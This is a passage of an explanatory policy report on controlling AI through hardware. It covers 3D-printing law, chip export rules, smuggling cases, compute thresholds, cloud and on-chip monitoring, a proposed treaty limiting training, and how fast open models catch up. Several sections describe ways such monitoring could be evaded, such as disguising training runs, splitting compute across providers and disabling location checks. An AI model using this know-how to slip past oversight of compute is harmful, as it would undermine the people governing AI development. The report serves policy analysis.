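The company had not given the court enough of this information and had earlier turned down a chance to add more, so the court did not decide whether files for printed guns can ever count as speech. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. The Court told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site.

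### Gun kits and the Supreme Court

Regulators have had more options when the dangerous thing is a physical object. People also make guns at home from kits of parts, which companies used to sell without serial numbers or background checks because the main part was unfinished. The police call these guns "ghost guns" because they are hard to trace. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates guns, issued a rule treating many kits and unfinished parts as firearms. Sellers then had to get a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers.

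The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. The majority held that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits and unfinished parts. The Court interpreted only the Act and did not decide whether such a rule violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms.

Two federal judges have since ruled against controls on these parts, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*. In August 2026 a judge in Texas sided with Defense Distributed and found the ATF rule unconstitutional. In September a judge in Delaware ruled against that state's ban on unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that American law treats as the gun itself. Delaware has asked her to reconsider. Regulating parts instead of design files avoided the dispute about free speech, but in the United States it led to one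 about the right to own guns.

Nobody knows how much printing has added to the number of ghost guns. Police sent federal authorities details of about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb (2026) in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*. But those figures do not separate printed guns from guns made from kits.

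### Locks for 3D printers

Six states tightened their laws on printed or untraceable guns in the first half of 2026, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. New Jersey extended its control of files by banning unlicensed people from possessing the instructions. Colorado banned the use of 3D printers to make guns, and New York regulated the printers themselves.

The New York law, set out in the State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), will forbid selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". The printer would have to check each file with detection software and refuse to print a gun or an illegal gun part. Gun businesses that break the rule would face a penalty of $5,000 per product. A gunsmith with both state and federal licences could buy an unlocked printer with the attorney general's written permission.

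None of this applies yet, because a companion section, the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), first requires a group of experts to recommend standards within a year of convening. If the experts find that blocking is not technically feasible, the requirement does not take effect until they decide that it is. Otherwise it could take effect in 2029. The state may also build a library of gun designs to help companies develop the software, but it must keep the library from leaking.

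California's law, signed on 26 September 2026, is weaker than the original bill. According to 3DPrint.com's *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), earlier versions would have made manufacturers certify each model, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The final law's limit on sales may never take effect, because it depends on ASTM International, a private standards body, publishing a standard for blocking technology. The state must check for one every three months from July 2027, but may stop in July 2029. If a standard appears and state officials find the technology feasible, they have up to two years to issue their own requirements, and the limit on sales starts a year after that. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* adds that people can keep the printers they already own.

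One supporter, Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which makes software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the method is ready for this job. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' efforts but predicts that they won't work, because criminals will alter the designs or print elsewhere. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects the software to block harmless pipes and wall hooks as well. Stricter software would catch more altered gun parts but also reject more harmless objects.

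The method resembles the screening of DNA orders, but it has a large disadvantage because the person it is meant to restrain keeps the 3D printer at home. A DNA company keeps control of its machines and can investigate a suspicious customer. According to Lieb, the number of printers worldwide has grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million now. A lock introduced in 2029 would not affect printers already sold.

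### How far the cases apply to model weights

Published model weights are much like PGP or the Liberator. A well-known company will probably obey an order to take the file down, but copies that other people have made will remain. PGP and the Liberator are therefore good evidence against a policy that relies on recalling a published model.

Encryption software and 3D-printed guns are poor evidence about controls that apply before the first copy exists. Zimmermann could write PGP on a personal computer, and a small group could design the Liberator. If the government had stopped them, someone else could have done the same work at little cost. Governments therefore had almost nothing to control at that stage. The weights of a leading AI model take far more compute to produce, so controls on chips can delay the first copy.

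Hardware can still matter after a model is released. PGP ran on home computers, and the cheapest 3D printers cost a few hundred dollars, but someone with the weights of a large AI model may need to buy or rent dozens of specialised chips to run it. This limits who can run the model and how many copies they can run at once, though it gives little protection against small models.

People sometimes cite the Clipper chip as a warning against building controls into AI chips. It failed mainly because people could get equally good encryption without it. A developer who refused a controlled AI chip would find it harder to get an equally good substitute, at least while so few companies make the best chips. But Blaze's discovery is a reason to let outsiders test any such control before millions of devices depend on it.

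The 40-bit limit is a closer parallel to AI policy than the chip or the printer, because it resembles a compute threshold. Both use a number that officials can check in place of something they can't easily measure. Both also become outdated as technology improves. The 40-bit limit became too strict because faster computers made 40-bit encryption too weak for honest users, while a fixed compute threshold becomes too loose because better training methods let developers build more capable, and possibly more dangerous, models without crossing it.

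American law may also give governments a reason to regulate hardware. Weights are long lists of numbers that hardly anyone can read, so a court using Krause's test might well treat them as functional. But researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which looks more like the exchange of ideas that the court protected in *Bernstein*. None of the cases settles the question. Limiting chip sales avoids most of this problem, because a chip is a product and selling one doesn't express an idea.

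The value of slowing ordinary users depends on the harm. If a model makes fraud easier, keeping it from most casual criminals could prevent many crimes, even if professionals get hold of it. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, controls would have to stop determined users, which the encryption controls did not do.

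## What controls on AI chips can reach

A government can control AI chips only where it can find, count or withhold them. This is easiest at the factories, because very few companies can do the hardest steps in making them. It gets harder as the chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies to the people who use them.

### From lithography machine to data centre

Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, designs them but doesn't make them. It sends each design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry builds up billions of transistors in layers on a disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the disc with light, and other machines add or remove material to match. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells lithography machines that use it.

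An AI chip needs fast memory close by, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. Packaging plants therefore mount the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory and connect them with very fine wiring. Server makers build the packaged chips into computers, often eight to a machine, and data centres link thousands of these computers together.

| Step | Companies able to do it at the leading edge in 2026 |
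|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML |
| Making the processors | Three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | A handful, led by TSMC |
| Building servers | Dozens |
| Running data centres | Hundreds |

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's AI chips. The table leaves out companies that get similar results less efficiently, such as SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei without EUV machines by exposing some layers several times, which costs more and produces more defective chips.

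Chips can get past even a control at the foundry. In 2024 TSMC learned that a chip it had made for another customer was in a Huawei product. An American rule of November 2026 requires foundries and packaging companies to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the designer has approved or authorised status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also affects designers in friendly countries. Those based in Israel, for example, can't qualify as "authorised" and have to seek individual approval.

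### Who has the computing power

Most large AI computers are in the United States and belong to companies. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI surveyed about 500 AI supercomputers, which it estimated held 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total capacity. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the sample and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent, twice their share in 2019. Chinese owners publish less about their machines, so the survey may have missed more of theirs.

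The largest machine in the survey, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. By late 2026 the largest sites needed nearly a gigawatt, about as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. Sites that large are hard to hide, but smaller collections of chips are common. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, several American universities have reported owning 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are widely used for AI.

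Governments and companies can act at several points between the factory and the user, but the measures are at very different stages.

| Control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences to export advanced chips | American law since October 2022 |
| Licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | American rule in force since 19 November 2026 |
| Duties for developers above a compute threshold | Law in the EU and California |
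| Software that recognises AI training in a data centre | Tested on users who weren't trying to hide it |
| Location checks on chips | Nvidia plans to require them of some customers; a bill in Congress would make them compulsory |
| Meters in chips that count or limit computation | Designs without a working prototype |

### Limits on exports

Shortly before the American controls began in October 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Earlier policy had aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking machines in 2023, but no international export-control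 regime explicitly covers AI chips.

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. The limit has been 4,800 since October 2023. Some chips below the limit also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area, because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips to match one above it. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the figures.

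The limits on chip exports have changed with politics as well as technology. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a faster version of the H100. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that selling China an older chip, while still withholding newer ones, would slow its efforts to make its own. Exports to China couldn't exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers. The chips also had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff on them there.

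By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

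By the end of 2026 China was limiting the trade too, so an American licence no longer guaranteed a sale. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

### Smuggling and renting

In the largest smuggling cases, the defendants allegedly bought whole servers and sent them to China through other Asian countries. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the largest case. Prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker used a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in spring 2025.

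The defendants allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers in a warehouse for auditors to inspect. Before a government inspection, the broker and an associate used a hair dryer to remove serial-number labels, then stuck them on the dummies. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the broker, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty in November 2026, while the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027. An inquiry led by Super Micro's board found no evidence that the company's current senior managers had known of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut's *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (2026).

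Other cases are smaller. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of which never left the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. A year later, prosecutors charged the owner of a Californian computer company over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). In Taiwan, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China.

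These sums include only the schemes that investigators found, and most of them are still allegations. But even one scheme could matter. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 for an H100, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 of them. Working together at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could do 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) in under three weeks. That is the European threshold for the most closely regulated models. If the smugglers split the chips among many buyers, each buyer could do far less.

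Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling. In November 2025 its spokesman said that the size and complexity of data centres made it extremely difficult to supply them with smuggled chips (Maruccia, 2025, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, in which Nvidia sells to computer makers, who sell to data centres and cloud companies (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*).

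Chinese companies could also rent compute from data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

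The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Data centres that serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and files monthly reports (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). This exception may be a weak point, because a CBS investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or resold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

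A customer just under the limit could do 10^25 operations in about a year, again at 40 per cent of top speed. It might also rent from several unconnected data centres, since the rule combines capacity only within one site or across linked sites. A court could also question the rule itself. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had campaigned for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act without one.

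The same rule scrapped a US control on exporting the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration had announced that control in January 2025, but nobody ever enforced it.

### China's own chips

The main economic argument against export limits is that they give China a reason to produce its own chips. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its products. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, calls this the strongest argument that supporters of tighter limits still have to answer.

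Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, is slower than Nvidia's best but good enough for much training and inference. Estimates of output are rough. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which would equal the number of H200s held in Hong Kong. Chinese factories are short of high-bandwidth memory and EUV machines, and the United States has restricted exports of both.

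Events in 2026 weaken Huang's argument. Washington offered to sell the H200, and Beijing held most of the chips at the border while it urged companies to buy Chinese ones. Huawei's protected market therefore came partly from its own government. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing also reportedly feared that the chips might contain hidden weaknesses because they had to pass through the United States. But four years of American restrictions had given Chinese leaders good reason not to depend on Nvidia again, so the renewed sales are a poor test of what would have happened without the controls.

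The controls have clearly made advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get, since people take risks to smuggle them. It is much less clear how much this has delayed Chinese AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the American lead at around six months, but nobody knows how large it would have been if China had been able to buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

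### Compute thresholds in law

The EU and California use compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Neither forbids anyone to train a large model.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold.

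California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Developers of models above it must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

These laws give regulators information about models they might otherwise have heard of only through the press. But regulators depend on developers' own figures, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and have no independent technical way to check them. A company could understate its compute, or split one project into several runs and count them separately. Lying would be legally and commercially risky for a large company because many employees would know. The system therefore probably works better for well-known developers than for secretive ones.

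The threshold is also hard to choose. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised American competitors in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, less than half the European threshold. Some researchers nevertheless want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26, because training runs keep growing and the present one will cover more and more ordinary models. A lower threshold covers more models that might be dangerous, but it also creates more work for developers whose models aren't dangerous.

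### Checks by cloud companies

Power use, network traffic and chip activity can help show what a cloud company's customer is doing with the chips, which billing records don't show. Training a model keeps many chips busy for long periods and sends heavy traffic between them. Software that looks for such patterns in these measurements identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in a test covering ten types of model, without reading the customer's data or code, according to Ansari.

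The people in that test weren't trying to hide anything. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their training as something else. It also works less well when customers split the training across several providers. Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms if the method were used widely. If software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 innocent projects, investigators would have 500 to check.

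Identity checks are simpler, and the November rule makes them more common. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should now keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including whether any have Chinese owners. If a data centre won't supply this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

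Checking ownership is less intrusive than checking use, but it also reveals less. A customer turned away by one company can try another or use a front company, as the smugglers did. This would be harder if providers shared their customers' names and usage, but sharing would also create a record of which businesses and researchers are working on AI. A government could misuse that record, though a threshold that excluded small customers would limit the damage.

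### Checks built into the chips

A check built into a chip could keep working after the chip is sold, resold or stolen. Location checks are the closest to being used. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key that identifies it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location. The method can show that a chip sold to Singapore isn't in Shanghai, but not who is using it.

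Nvidia plans to require location verification from some overseas cloud customers, according to Seattle Chinese Times' *Nvidia Faces Intensified Congressional Scrutiny Over AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). Jensen Huang also told the Senate about Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which is meant to help detect diverted chips (Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*). The Chip Security Act, still before Congress in early December, would require location tracking for advanced chips. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case couldn't respond to a location check. But smugglers could disconnect the real servers from the internet, and an inspector would then know only that the chips had stopped responding.

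Checks on usage are much further off. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from ready to speculative and puts meters that count a chip's operations in the third of four grades, meaning that they still need research. There are three main designs:

- Engineers could scatter thousands of tiny locks across the chip. Each would allow a set amount of computation and then stop until it received a new licence. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but an attacker could reach them all over the chip's surface.
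- They could put a separate guard processor in a sealed case with the chip, where it would watch everything that goes in and out. This is easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and an attacker would need to defeat only one device.
- They could adapt the counters that H100s already use to measure their own performance. This would be cheapest and least secure, because engineers built those counters for finding faults and software can reach them.

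The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started at the beginning of 2027, the meters could become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may make many more of its own chips, which would not have American meters.

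Ansari thinks it may be enough if tampering with the meters leaves traces that an inspector can find, as with the seals on nuclear material, so the meters don't have to be unbreakable. That is reasonable for chips in a known data centre, but of little use for chips that inspectors can't locate.

Meters that can also stop a chip face a larger objection, because whoever issued the licences could shut down a foreign hospital's computers as easily as an illegal training run. A thief who stole the licensing keys could do the same. Foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid chips with such a lock, and China's suspicion of the H200, which has no known lock of this kind, suggests that they might.

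### A worldwide limit on training

The strictest detailed proposal comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation. The institute expects that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could still use existing models.

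| Training compute | What the agreement would do |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | Allow it without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Require approval in advance and allow monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Ban it, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology |

The ban starts at a tenth of the European threshold and would have covered DeepSeek-R1. The limit for further training of existing models is lower, at 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. Each training run in the middle band would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

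To enforce this, the agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility, which is stricter than requiring owners to register them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect almost no private individuals, but it would affect universities that have 100 to 300 H100s. A hidden cluster of 16 running at 40 per cent of top speed would need about five years to do 10^24 operations. But it could do 10^22 in under three weeks, so the limit would protect the ban much better than it would protect the rule on approvals.

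Intelligence agencies and police would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring only new chips would be too risky, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's total that is. They would rely at first on inspectors with physical access, since the meters don't exist yet. By contrast, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that would report its use directly to an international agency, and the agency could lower the limits as methods improved.

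Limits on chips would not be enough even under this plan. Because training methods keep improving, the agreement would also restrict research on them and have inspectors interview the researchers. Countries that did not join would face export controls and sanctions. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could act to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse powers to centralise AI hardware and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could gain unmatched power. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close and would concentrate power in this way, but someone who doubts either point will see the surveillance as a certain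 harm with only a speculative benefit.

The agreement would also concentrate power in the United States and China. They would be the only initial members of its governing council, and either could veto a permanent change to the limits. Other countries would have to give up advanced AI research on terms set by the two that lead it. The United States and China would both have to trust the inspections enough to stop competing, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither yet has the political will.

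## What spreads beyond the chips: copied models, cheaper training and ordinary computers

Chip controls weaken when a model's weights get out and when training gets cheaper, and both are now happening quickly.

### One training run, many copies

A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). "A few" is too low for the largest open-weight models of late 2026, because the chips have to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory while it runs. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The file is about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 1.4 terabytes but usually makes the model somewhat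 worse. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them to hold even the smaller file.

Memory is harder to provide than computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights, or 4 per cent, to produce each piece of text. But the next piece may need different weights, so all of them have to be kept in memory.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a set-up for running the previous version, Kimi K3, on 64 or more AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* adds that vLLM, a free program for running models, needs at least eight of Nvidia's much newer GB300s to run it. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, concedes that most people who have a copy of K3 can't run it. At the 2025 price of an H100, 64 chips would cost about $2 million. Few individuals could pay that, but many companies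 could, and it is less than 1 per cent of the cost of the hardware that Barnett assumes for training.

Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Barnett gives a total of about 1 terabyte for the top open models, and even Kimi K3.1 Pro, in its compressed form, fits on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody can recall such a file once many people have it, as with PGP and the printed pistol. A developer that releases its weights also gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, lists these means in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, repair its safeguards or withdraw the model, but after an open release it can do none of this to the copies that other people run.

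### How far open models lag behind

Closed models have generally been the most capable, so the time open-weight models take to catch up, or their lag, indicates how long a new ability stays under its developer's control. Epoch AI measured this lag by comparing the best open-weight model on each day with the best earlier closed models, using an index that combines many tests. The lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to October 2025. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if the closed model was not significantly better, and requiring the open model to score strictly higher would lengthen the lag to six months. Mozilla got 4.4 months using data from METR, a research non-profit that rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time.

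*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives newer figures. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

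The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. On short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

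All these figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, so the comparison omits them. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts that may run them badly. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

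Part of the lag is a developer's choice. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The released model solved 81 per cent of the problems in a company hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. The reduction is modest, and another developer may not remove such data.

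AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Four to seven months is long enough to fix a known flaw in a web browser, but very short for replacing a hospital's computers.

### From data centres to home computers

A capability spreads much further once it runs on equipment that people already own. In 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch added that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

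Mozilla's figures from September 2026 also support this. On an index where the leading model scored about 63, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 52.6, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 40. The widely quoted lag of about four months therefore applies to people who rent access to a large open model or own a great deal of hardware. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a single gaming card would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, a forecast he called conservative. Since GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models from February 2026 on AISI's short tasks, such abilities would take nearly two years to move from the closed frontier to a home computer. This is only one speaker's forecast, but it is more cautious than Epoch's finding would suggest.

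Meanwhile the best open models are getting bigger. *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reports that China's largest had 1.6 trillion weights before July 2026, and that Kimi K3 then came close to 3 trillion. So the hardware needed to run the best open model has been rising, which matters to someone worried about a rival army's best system. But the hardware needed for any particular ability has been falling, which matters to someone worried about a model that can help a poisoner.

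### How fast training gets cheaper

Better model designs, data and training procedures keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, the number of years until it needs only 10^24, a hundredth as much, is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly gain. The last column repeats the calculation for 10^22. The worldwide agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let anyone train below that level without approval.

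| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10^24 is enough | Years until 10^22 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Doing 10^26 operations would take 100,000 H100s about a month at 40 per cent of their top speed, and 10^24 would take 1,000 H100s the same time. Some American universities have 300 H100s, which could do 10^24 operations in a little over three months. At the slowest rate in the table, a government would have about four years before the requirement fell from 10^26 to 10^24, which may be enough time to negotiate a treaty. At the fastest rate, it would have about as long as it takes to pass an ordinary law.

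Barnett's figures don't show which rate is right. The estimates differ partly because one method tracks how well models predict text and another tracks their test scores. Better data and extra training after the main run can raise test scores a great deal with little effect on text prediction, so estimates based on test scores usually show faster progress. Some of that progress isn't real if developers tune their models to the tests.

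The choice of models to compare matters even more, as Epoch's data on individual models show. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher 21 months later with about 3.3 × 10^24, a gain in efficiency of roughly 3 times a year, or somewhat more because DeepSeek-V3 was the better model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, and a new version of DeepSeek-R1 matched its score only three months later with about 4 × 10^24. That pace would mean a gain of several thousand times a year, which is far too fast to be a real rate of progress. The gap more likely arises because the first company to reach a level seldom does it with the least compute. That company may also have trained its model for abilities that the index doesn't measure, and the company that follows can learn from what the leader has published.

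Some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a small experiment can give the wrong rate for a leading model. Closed developers also rarely disclose how much compute they used, and Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative".

An estimate based on how quickly other companies catch up with the leaders is probably the better guide to how soon a known ability will become cheap while the leaders keep working. It is a poor guide to what would happen under a halt, because followers would have no new work from the leaders to learn from.

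### Training across several sites

Cheaper training reduces the number of chips a developer needs, and distributed training lets the developer spread them across distant sites. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips share their results after every step. This takes very fast connections, so developers put the chips in one building or a few linked ones. In a common form of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine what their copies have learned. The sites exchange far less data, so slower connections are enough. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can waste some of the computation.

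In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights using machines on three continents, an early public example of distributed training. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing more efficient methods.

As distributed training improves, it weakens rules that depend on the size of a single cluster. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, or by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have. Barnett accepts that monitoring smaller clusters would make the system more intrusive. But distributed training doesn't reduce the total amount of computation, so a limit on how many chips a country can obtain would still slow its training.

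### Longer inference and distillation

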